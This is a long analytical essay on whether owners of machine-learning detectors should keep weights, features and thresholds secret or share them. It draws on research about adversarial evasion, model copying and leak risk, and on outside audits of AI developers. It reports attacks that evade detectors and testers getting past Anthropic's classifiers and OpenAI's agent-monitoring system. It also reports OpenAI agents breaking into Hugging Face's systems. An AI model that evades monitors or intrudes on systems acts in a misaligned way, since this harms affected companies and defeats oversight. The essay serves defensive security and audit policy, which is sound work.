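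A computer can generate a new encryption key in a fraction of a second, but replacing a detector's weights requires retraining. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris put the cost of training a conventional model at up to $100,000 and say that hardening a model against adversarial examples can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

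Replacing a detector's weights also protects less than replacing a key. A stolen key reveals nothing about its replacement, but retraining usually uses much of the same data, so the new detector may repeat many of the old one's mistakes. For example, Yang and colleagues copied 11 antivirus products, and the copies still matched the originals almost as well after seven months of updates. They made the copies entirely from the products' verdicts, so the weights also fail the condition about queries.

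The other parts of a detector compare as follows.

| Part | How the owner can replace it after a leak | What queries can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrain, though old mistakes may remain | An approximate copy |
| Features | Redesign the detector and retrain | Often, which parts of an input matter |
| Training data | Rarely possible, since past fraud reports cannot be collected again | Some general facts |
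| Architecture and pretraining | Start from another model and retrain | Perhaps some clues, and an attacker can also guess from popular models |
| Threshold | Change one number | A close estimate, if the detector returns scores |
| A random choice made afresh for each input | Nothing to replace, since the next choice is new | Past choices, but not the next one |

Only the random choice meets both conditions. Carlini and colleagues give fresh randomness as an example of an acceptable secret, as long as the defence still works when the attacker knows the probabilities. They contrast this with a single random vector that the owner picks once and adds to every output. An attacker who can predict the normal output could recover that vector by subtracting the prediction from what the system returns.

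Most detectors were not built around such a secret, so an owner who follows Kerckhoffs strictly must assume that attackers know everything. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing under this assumption because a defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. They had also seen most proposed defences fail soon after publication, often because the developers had tried only standard attacks. Hidost's developers had tested it only against weaker attacks than the one Xu and colleagues later used.

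That advice is about how to test a defence, and it does not imply that every real attacker has the weights. Carlini and colleagues say that an evaluation would look very different if it were meant to protect a particular spam detector from people without access to the model. An owner can reasonably test against a fully informed attacker and still keep the weights private.

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can slow attackers, but that delay may be getting shorter. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, wrote that AI had made it far cheaper to turn small pieces of public information into working attacks on software, but also thought that AI helped developers fix faults much faster. This was one practitioner's view of ordinary software. Detector owners may benefit less from faster repairs, because a programmer can often fix a software fault by changing a few lines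 of code, while a detector's weakness may be spread across millions of weights.

### The case for keeping things secret

Fraud investigators have long taken for granted that detection methods should be kept secret. In their 2002 review *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand argued that describing these methods publicly in great detail made no sense, because it would give criminals the information they needed to evade them.

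Secrecy can be useful even if some attackers get past it. Bolton and Hand noted that new criminals are always entering the field, and many don't know which detection methods worked against their predecessors. Old detection tools therefore keep catching people long after experts have learned to avoid them. A published description would help these newcomers most, since the experts may already know what it contains.

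Bolton and Hand also described how secrecy had hindered their field. Researchers could not get data, companies censored their results, and outsiders found it hard to judge whether a method worked. When a bank hid its methods from criminals, other banks and people who might have improved those methods could not see them either.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, question whether attackers with full knowledge are realistic. They accept that an attacker could learn the main model by querying it or building a surrogate. But a separate tamper check, which looks for signs that someone has altered an input to fool the model, is harder to learn because the attacker may never see its output. They advise owners not to return "don't know" when the check finds an attack, since attackers could then query the check too.

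In their view, anyone who knew both the model and the tamper check would have to be a well-placed insider or be working with one. They think owners should stop insiders by restricting and monitoring access rather than relying on the model to do it. They add that an owner could install several tamper checks and pick one at random for each input, so that even an insider could not predict which one to evade.

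Miller and colleagues report tests of the tamper check on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. An attacker who knew only the main model got at most about 13% of altered images past both the model and the check. An attacker who also knew the check reached about 25%. Hiding the check therefore reduced the attacker's best success rate by about 12 percentage points. The tests used versions of one attack, and an attack designed later might do better.

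This argument is less reassuring for an owner who shares a detector than for one who keeps it in-house. Every vendor employee who can open the model is an insider, and the owner cannot supervise those people directly. If ten firms hold copies of the model and its tamper check, an attacker can look for help among the employees of all ten.

Raff and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Miller's by considering business risk. They judge evasion with full knowledge of the model to be an impractical threat for most companies, since anyone able to steal a model and its data probably has easier ways to do damage. A malware author, for instance, can scramble a program's contents with a readily available packing tool instead of computing an adversarial example. They make exceptions for companies that have suffered a breach and for models that customers can take apart, such as Cylance's. Sharing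 a detector makes both exceptions more likely to apply, because it creates more places where a breach could occur and sometimes puts a copy in a product.

They also calculate when it is worth paying for a hardened model, which would depend less on secrecy. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by hardening. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that attacks on the hardened model cause no errors beyond its usual ones. The two error rates are then:

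Ordinary model: (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p* = 1 − *A* + *pA*

Hardened model: 1 − *A* + *z*

If all errors are equally harmful, hardening is worthwhile only when *z* is less than *pA*. If the original model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the hardened version must be more than 94.05% accurate. This threshold leaves out the extra cost of training.

Real hardened models often lose more accuracy than that. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested many public image classifiers, some of which their developers had defended against adversarial examples. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the undefended models averaged 75.78% accuracy and the defended ones 71.66%. By the formula above, that 4.12-point loss would be worth accepting only if more than 5.4% of inputs were attacks (4.12/75.78).

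Hardening is easier to justify if attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes. In the example with 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, suppose that an error on an attack does ten times as much harm as any other error. The hardened model would then break even at about 86.3% accuracy. A bank facing large frauds might therefore choose hardening, while a website filtering nuisance posts might rely on secrecy and accept that one occasionally gets through.

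### Repeated attacks, learning and repair

In a 2001 draft, Swire tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy and cryptographers distrust it, using the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but anyone who sees or hears about it will walk around the pit. Secrecy therefore works best against a first attack. It loses value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned.

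Such traps work poorly in software. Swire imagines a program with twelve routes to a forbidden function, eleven of which make the program freeze permanently. A hacker with one copy has an eleven in twelve chance of losing it. A hacker with many copies can try every route, then post the safe one online. Someone who copies a detector from a vendor's product has an even easier task, because the copy still works after a failed attempt.

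Swire also compares the pit with a hidden camera. An attacker who sees a companion fall into a pit learns where it is, but can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. A malware scanner that shows its verdict is like the pit, while the hospital system that looks for improper access to records is more like the camera, as long as it does not immediately confront the people it flags. Secrecy can protect a detector like the hospital's for much longer.

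Applying these factors to four kinds of detector gives the following rough ranking.

| Detector | How freely attackers can try | What each try teaches them | Likely value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus product on the attacker's own computer | Without limit and unseen | The verdict | Low |
| Upload filter on a public platform | Often, but the owner can watch | Whether the post stays up | Low to moderate |
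| Bank's fraud detector | Each failure may cost an account | Whether the payment goes through | Moderate |
| Monitor inside a company's own network | Rarely | Little, unless someone responds visibly | High |

The ranking can change when the owner shares the detector. If a vendor's copy of the network monitor leaks, an attacker can test against it privately as often as they like, and the monitor loses the advantage that put it at the bottom of the table. A leak would matter less for the antivirus product, because attackers can already test against it this way.

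Defenders can make repeated attacks more like first attacks. In Swire's example, they fill in some of the pits and dig new ones at unpredictable times, so an old map becomes useless. Retraining a detector has a similar purpose. Raff and colleagues note that even quarterly retraining limits how long an attack stays useful, although they consider that schedule slow. Retraining helps only to the extent that the new version makes different mistakes, so the small change in the antivirus products over seven months is discouraging.

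Whether to disclose something also depends on how much disclosure helps defenders. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, weighs this against how much it helps attackers, which produces four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

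The same information can fall into different cases depending on who receives it. Sharing the weights with a firm that only runs the detector belongs in the military case, because the firm will not use them to find faults but could leak them. Sharing the same weights with an auditor who looks for faults and reports them belongs under information sharing. Publicizing an evasion method that criminals already use is closer to the open-source case, since the criminals learn nothing new and everyone else is warned.

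In much open-source software, any capable user can fix a fault and share the fix, but an outsider who finds a fault in a proprietary detector usually has to report it and wait for the owner to retrain. Disclosure then helps the defence only if the owner acts on the report, while an attacker can use the same fault at once.

Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders little when they can identify one another reliably and someone has the authority to improve the defences. It helps more when many outsiders depend on a system and nobody can reach only the friendly ones. For example, an owner with three vendors can tell each of them about a fault in confidence, but an owner whose engine runs in thousands of products may not be able to, because telling that many people would probably alert attackers too.

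A practical weakness of Swire's model is that it ranks each factor as high or low and gives no numbers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the model but called it semi-mathematical for this reason. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel said he thought the comparisons with physical security were worthless and that Swire had not proved that secrecy works better against first attacks. Swire replied that he was describing how much easier a secret is to probe when an attacker can try repeatedly.

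Experiments on detectors now provide some of the missing numbers, and they support Swire on this point. For example, the Android attackers that McFadden and colleagues studied needed fewer than eight queries per app on average. Keeping a model secret soon stops protecting it if attackers can safely make even a few tries.

Owners may also want secrecy for competitive reasons. Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates this motive from security. A company may want to keep its training methods from rivals even if publishing them would not help anyone evade the detector. A vendor refused information on security grounds could reasonably ask which attack the information would make easier.

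### What it is worth to hide one fact

Fenaux and colleagues measured how much an owner gains by keeping secret whether its model is defended against adversarial examples. They used nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, 18 of which served as surrogates. The attacker chooses a defended or an undefended surrogate, alters an image to fool it, and submits the result to the target once, without querying the target beforehand.

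Attackers generally did better when the surrogate matched the target. The figures below show the percentage of altered ImageNet images that the target misclassified under VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks. Higher percentages mean the attack was more successful.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

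Suppose the owner has to reveal its choice of model before the attacker picks a surrogate. If the model is undefended, the attacker picks an undefended surrogate and the error rate is 58.16%. If the model is defended, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. The owner therefore uses the defended model.

If the choice stays hidden, the owner can do slightly better by making it at random. Let *q* be the probability of using an undefended model. The attacker's expected results are:

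Undefended surrogate: 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 30.01 + 28.15*q*

Defended surrogate: 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*) = 36.41 − 1.57*q*

As *q* rises, the first result gets worse for the owner and the second gets better. The owner does best where the two are equal, at *q* = 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%. With either surrogate, the attacker then achieves an error rate of 36.07%. Hiding the choice therefore lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.41% to 36.07%.

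The owner could announce the 21.53% figure without losing any of this. An attacker who knew it would still get 36.07% from either surrogate and could do no better. Only the result of each random draw has to stay secret. Fenaux and colleagues did not allow for this in the open version of their game, where the owner had to commit to one model and reveal which. Their 0.34 points are therefore the loss from revealing the draw, not the policy. This fits Kerckhoffs's rule well, since the policy can be public and the draw, like a key, is small and easy to replace.

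The gain from secrecy also depends on randomness. If an owner always defends its model, keeping that secret doesn't help against an attacker who guesses correctly, and the error rate is still 36.41%. If the attacker wrongly expects an undefended model, the rate is 30.01%, or 6.40 points lower. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier tests of such attacks had used only undefended surrogates. Attackers who copied those methods would have made the same mistake, but anyone who has read the new results can avoid it.

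Even the 0.34 points are mostly not due to better resistance to attack. The error rates include pictures that the models get wrong without any attack (24.22% for undefended targets and 28.34% for defended ones). Subtracting these baseline rates leaves only the errors that the attack adds.

| Attacker's surrogate | Errors added, undefended target | Errors added, defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.94 | 1.67 |
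| Defended | 10.62 | 8.07 |

On this count, the defended model is better for the owner whichever surrogate the attacker picks, so the owner does best by always using it, and hiding that choice gains nothing against an attacker who expects it. The original mixture included the undefended model because it makes fewer ordinary mistakes. When the calculation is repeated for all nine attacks on ImageNet, secrecy helps against only one, AutoAttack, and the benefit there falls from 0.64 points to 0.04. The original calculation is not wrong, since an owner may well care about ordinary mistakes too, but it is weak evidence about evasion.

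Fenaux and colleagues found that openness helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, the advantage was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. These differences are small compared with the effect of other choices in the experiment. Against defended ImageNet models, for example, VNI-FGSM scored between 34.35% and 36.41% depending on which of three defended surrogates it used.

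Assuming that the attacker gets only one attempt per image also makes the owner's position look safer than it would often be. If the owner picks a model at random for every submission, an altered image that fools only the undefended model has a 21.53% chance of passing each time. An attacker who submits it five times has a 70% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.7847⁵). To prevent this, the owner would have to recognise repeated images or use a secret key to pick the same model for every copy of an image.

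The study leaves open most of what an owner would want to know before sharing a detector. It used general image classifiers that sort pictures into many categories, and it counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas someone attacking a detector usually needs one particular wrong answer, "harmless". The attackers did not have the target's weights and could not query it, but their surrogates came from the same public image collections as the targets, so the study does not show how much hiding the training data would protect a model. Fenaux and colleagues set aside attackers who have the weights because companies usually guard them closely, but that may change when a vendor receives a copy. Their result shows that hiding whether a model is defended gives very little protection against a well-prepared attacker, but it does not show that the same is true of hiding the weights.

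### When hiding the rule harms honest users

Secrecy can also make a detector worse for people who have done nothing wrong. Much of the research on strategic classification, which studies systems whose users change their behaviour to get a better result, assumes that users know the rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) considered users who have to guess it, as loan applicants often do. They defined the "price of opacity" as the error rate when the rule is hidden minus the error rate when it is public. They proved that this price is positive under some conditions, which means that the owner would make fewer mistakes in those cases by publishing the rule.

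For example, suppose an online marketplace gives each new seller a suspicion score and flags anyone who scores 30 or more. Honest sellers start at 40 and fraudsters at 55. Anyone who knows what the detector looks for can lower their score by up to 20 points, for instance by supplying documents.

| | Starting score | Lowest score with knowledge of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sellers | 40 | 20 |
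| Fraudsters | 55 | 35 |

If the marketplace publishes the rule, honest sellers supply the documents and score below 30. Fraudsters supply what they can but still score 35, so the detector classifies every seller correctly. If it hides the rule and keeps the same threshold, honest sellers do not know what to supply, stay at 40 and get flagged.

The marketplace could hide the rule and raise the threshold to 50. Honest sellers would pass without doing anything, and fraudsters at 55 would be flagged. This works perfectly until fraudsters learn the rule, from a leak or by trial and error, and lower their scores to 35 to pass. If the marketplace then moved the threshold back to 30, it would flag every honest seller who still did not know the rule.

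In this example, the secret rule is safe only until a fraudster learns it, a risk the public rule avoids. But the result depends on the numbers. If fraudsters could easily lower their scores by 40 points, they would reach 15 and pass under the public rule, and the marketplace would do better to hide it. An owner should therefore ask whether honest users can meet a published requirement more easily than attackers can fake it.

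This question is most relevant to detectors that assess people or businesses over time, such as those that screen accounts and payments. Makers of legitimate software also have a reason to learn why an antivirus product flags their programs. The question is less relevant to deepfake detection, since people who upload genuine videos seldom prepare them with a detector in mind. Owners can also publish what they expect from honest users without releasing the weights, which an attacker could use to calculate the easiest way to imitate those users.

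### An estimate of what a leak costs

The weights are worth far more to an attacker than the fact that Fenaux and colleagues studied. A rough estimate of the cost of sharing them multiplies the chance of a leak by the advantage that a leak would give:

Expected cost = *L* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

*L* is the chance that the weights leak within a year, *s*₁ is the attacker's success rate with the weights, and *s*₀ is the success rate without them. In the deepfake study by Mamede and colleagues, the more successful attack overall had an *s*₁ of 99.96%. Without the weights, it succeeded 19.5% of the time on average with a single surrogate, and would have succeeded 64.5% of the time if the attacker could always pick the best of many surrogates, none too similar to the target. The table uses both figures for *s*₀ and keeps the earlier invented assumption that each vendor has an independent 2% chance of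 leaking per year.

| Vendors with the weights | Chance of a leak in a year | Added success if *s*₀ is 19.5% | Added success if *s*₀ is 64.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 9.6% | 7.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 18.3% | 14.7 points | 6.5 points |
| 20 | 33.2% | 26.7 points | 11.8 points |

With ten vendors, sharing the weights would raise the attacker's expected success rate from 19.5% to about 34% in one case and from 64.5% to about 71% in the other. The increase is smaller for the detector that is already easy to evade, but the attacker still succeeds against it much more often.

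Raff and colleagues cite tests under realistic conditions in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. With those figures, the same 18.3% chance of a leak raises attackers' expected success rate by at least 12.3 percentage points, which is similar to the earlier result.

The estimate makes several assumptions, most of which overstate the loss. It assumes that every leak reaches an attacker who can use it. If only one leak in four did, the losses for ten vendors would fall to 3.7 and 1.6 points. It also assumes that the attacker has the weights from the first day of the year, whenever the leak happens. If leaks were spread evenly over the year, the attacker would lack the weights for about half of it, which would roughly halve the average loss in that year.

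Retraining could reduce the loss further. Suppose the owner retrains every three months and each new version makes a stolen copy useless. A copy stolen at a random moment would be useful for six weeks on average, about an eighth of a year. For ten vendors, the average loss over the year would be about 1.8 points in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Retraining is unlikely to work that well. When Serrano and colleagues retrained their detectors on adversarial examples, attacks computed from the old weights still succeeded 20.2% of the time. An intruder who stayed inside a vendor's network could also steal every new version.

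Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. The 2% risk is invented, and it may be closer to 100% for a vendor that puts the detector in a product for customers. The success rates come from research detectors of deepfakes, and the gap between them could be wider for other detectors. If a company's internal monitor gave outsiders no feedback and they almost never evaded it, *s*₀ would be close to zero, and giving the weights to ten vendors would raise the expected evasion rate by about 18 points. The estimate also counts each evasion equally, although a criminal with the weights might save them for the one fraud or intrusion that matters most.

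## What outsiders with access find and whether it gets fixed

An estimate of the harm from a leak covers only one side of the decision to share. An outsider with access may also find a weakness and report it, and the owner may repair it before an attacker finds it. The owner benefits only if all four steps (finding, reporting, repairing, and doing so in time) succeed. If each succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, the owner would benefit from about 24% of the weaknesses that access could have revealed (0.7⁴).

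### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that opening a system to inspection should help attackers and defenders equally under certain assumptions. He took these assumptions from research on software reliability, in which testers try inputs at random, find the most obvious flaws first, and remove each flaw they find. After *t* hours of testing, they find flaws at a rate of about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing time therefore halves the rate.

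Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw *λ* times harder to find. If the defenders tested for *t* hours with the code and the attacker works without it, the attacker finds flaws at a rate of *K*/*λt*. If the defenders also lacked the code, their *t* hours were worth only *t*/*λ* hours of testing with it, so someone with the code would find the remaining flaws at a rate of *λK*/*t*. The attacker, who doesn't have the code, works *λ* times more slowly and finds them at a rate of *K*/*t*.

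For example, let *K* be 1, *t* be 10,000 hours and *λ* be 10. An attacker needs 10,000 hours on average to find a flaw if both attackers and defenders have the code, or if neither does. If only the defenders have it, the attacker needs 100,000 hours, and if only the attacker has it, 1,000. An owner who gives an auditor access to a detector's internals hopes for the 100,000-hour case. The worst case, 1,000 hours, is a detector whose internals leak before any outsider has inspected it.

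Anderson (2005) recalled in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that some readers took the theorem as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. He had argued that any real difference must come from asymmetries between the two sides, and several of these asymmetries matter for learned detectors.

A large number of rare flaws favours the attacker. In Anderson's example, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one, and can find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, but there is only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. Learned detectors seem to have this problem. In the deepfake experiments, attackers with the weights found a working change for almost every image they tried. An owner who fixes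 such failures one at a time will never catch up, so an outsider's report is most valuable when it identifies a cause that many failures share.

Ordinary users also help the owner of a detector less than they help other software companies. Anderson expected testing without source code to overtake testing with source code, because many more people can do it. If 20,000 outsiders each worked the same hours as a paid tester but were only 1% as efficient, they would do the work of 200 paid testers. His argument assumes that people notice failures and report them. Users notice when a program crashes, and they can report spam that reaches their inbox, but when a deepfake detector misses a fake, the person who made the fake is the most likely to know.

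Different testers find different flaws. Anderson notes that a program may seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, then show several faults as soon as a second person tries it. This happened with Hidost, which Xu and colleagues evaded far more often than its developers had. These differences are a reason to use several testing firms with different methods, although each firm adds to the risk of a leak.

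### What deeper access reveals

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only submit queries will miss problems. An auditor with the weights can run stronger attacks and study how the model works internally. Auditors can also use the code, the training data and the owner's test results to decide where to look.

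The deepfake experiments by Mamede and colleagues support the point about stronger attacks. Their attacks almost always succeeded with the target's weights but usually failed with a single surrogate, so an auditor with only surrogates might have concluded that the detectors resisted most attacks. Queries can make up much of the difference, because an auditor doesn't have to hide from the owner and can submit far more of them than most attackers could. Query access may therefore be enough to show that someone can evade a detector, but it is less useful for finding out why, which the owner needs to know to fix the detector against more than the reported files.

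Developers of general AI models have the most public experience with outside testing. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. The US and British governments have set up institutes that test models. In the institutes' first joint test, in 2024, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

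In September 2025, both companies described later work with the institutes. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found ways past its classifiers, the detectors that screen conversations with its models. One of the findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking only the reported attack. OpenAI wrote that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. This difference would make sense if software flaws are easier to fix than a detector's blind spots, but these are only two examples, and the companies chose to publish them.

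The closest recent equivalent to an audit of a proprietary detector was a review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in the system during the summer of 2026. It also reports that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

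Outsiders who are granted access may still receive incomplete evidence. METR and Redwood also investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps, so they would have had worse evidence if they had stopped after two days.

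Outsiders may also have too much material to read. The same investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), investigator Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A vendor auditing a detector that makes millions of decisions a day would face a similar problem and would need to know which decisions to sample.

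### What evaluators may see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access to its offices and internal systems, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The evaluators mostly study general AI models, but the companies face the same choice as a detector's owner, because the information that makes an audit useful could also be used to cause harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

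Six METR employees have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears evaluators who may also work for other companies could leak the architecture, but that the company generally tries to share it when an assessment really needs it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six employees' work.

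Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides define in advance. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also developing a middle tier that would let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

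Redaction can remove a lot of the evidence. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader scope than the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. The report states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers have a rough idea of what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

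OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, describes a different task for each of the four evaluators. Two of them published their own accounts of the terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
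| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement | Findings, subject to redaction |
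| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Few published details | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the assessments but pointed out that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators access like an employee's. Critics, including three safety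 researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, saw the new terms as a retreat from that promise.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing publicly about the scope of the evaluation. Alex Meinke of Apollo wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side had named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to tell how restrictive the arrangement is.

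Limiting an audit's scope hurts a detector's owner more than limiting what gets published, because an auditor can't find flaws in parts of the system the owner has excluded. When the public report is redacted, the owner can still read the full version and fix the flaws it describes. After the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. But publication puts pressure on an owner to act, and an owner who controls what gets published can ignore a report with few consequences.

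Evaluators who depend on an owner for access may also become more cautious in what they write. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators influenced how they drafted and edited the report. A testing firm that hopes an owner will renew its contract has a similar reason to be cautious.

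### Whether the owner repairs the flaw

Owners can be slow to act even when a flaw is easy to fix. Anderson cites research that found IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. His own team once gave a company nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Anderson thought little would get done without the threat of publication. Owners want time to respond, and in its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for a chance to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

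How long an owner can safely take to fix a flaw depends on how soon attackers are likely to find it too. If they would need a year on average, with the same chance of success every day, they would have a 22% chance of finding it within three months and a 53% chance within nine (1 − *e*^(−0.25) and 1 − *e*^(−0.75)).

Even an owner who acts at once may be unable to repair a detector fully. In *Securing AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared machine-learning flaws with ordinary software flaws. It found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly, and add significant expense or make the system perform worse. It therefore recommended that people who report such flaws emphasise other ways to limit the damage. For instance, a company that cannot fix its fraud detector quickly could have staff check large payments by hand.

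CSET also points out that companies often adapt a model to each user. A flaw in one customer's version of a detector may not exist in another's, so testing one version is weak evidence about the others, and each may need its own repair. CSET wants reports to include working examples of the attack, because without them it is hard to tell which models are affected. For a detector, those examples are inputs that already evade it, so a leaked report could do as much harm as leaked internals until the owner fixes the flaw.

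Retraining experiments support CSET's view that repairs tend to be partial. Serrano and colleagues found that retraining stopped most attacks prepared on a different architecture for familiar images, but did not help for unfamiliar ones. In the older PDFrate study, retraining gave almost no protection against an attack the detector had not trained on.

Fixing a reported flaw can also make a detector less accurate on ordinary inputs, as hardening often does. An owner might reasonably leave the flaw unfixed after deciding that a rare evasion does less harm than thousands of extra false alarms.

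Incomplete repair upsets the balance in Anderson's model, which assumes that defenders remove every flaw they find. Let *f* be the share they remove, and let *E*₀ be the rate at which someone with full access would have found flaws before any testing. If both sides have access, an attacker finds flaws at a rate of about:

(1 − *f*)*E*₀ + *fK*/*t*

More testing shrinks the second part but not the first, which comes from flaws the owner knows about but has not removed. If neither side has access, the first part falls to (1 − *f*)*E*₀/*λ* and the second stays the same, so openness now helps the attacker more than the defender. The table keeps the earlier values for *K*, *t* and *λ* and assumes an attacker with access would originally have found a flaw every 10 hours.

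| Who has access to the internals | Attacker's average time if the owner repairs every reported flaw | Attacker's average time if the owner repairs 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10,000 hours | 481 hours |
| Both sides | 10,000 hours | 50 hours |
| Defenders only | 100,000 hours | 498 hours |
| Attackers only | 1,000 hours | 48 hours |

If the owner repairs every reported flaw, giving only the defenders access makes the attacker's search ten times longer. If the owner repairs 80% of them, giving only the defenders access adds just 17 hours, because the attacker can still find the flaws that remain. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the unrepaired flaws are a random fifth of the total. An owner who repaired the most obvious flaws first would do much better. Even so, the benefits of outside scrutiny that Hall and colleagues describe depend heavily on how many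 of the reported flaws the owner can repair.

### Releasing a model for outsiders to study

A release can also help defenders other than the owner. The security company Endgame, which joined Elastic in 2019, published a malware detection model and dataset called EMBER, partly so that researchers could study attacks on it. Endgame also released a tool that automatically altered malicious programs to evade machine-learning detectors. Its researchers explained their reasons in Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, written in 2019 shortly after OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2.

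The researchers conceded that EMBER could help an attacker because it showed how a modern malware detector worked. They thought that educating other defenders and being open with them mattered more, and that knowing a model's weaknesses would help security teams prepare for attacks. They also wanted others to be able to check results, because it is easy to train a model that does well only on examples its developer chose. They published the attack tool together with the best defence they knew.

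Endgame limited the risk by building the tool around a model that resembled commercial products but did not copy any of them. An attacker who learned to evade the model would still have to make the attack work on a real product. However, this also limits what a product's owner can learn from the tool, because the research model and the product may not have the same flaws.

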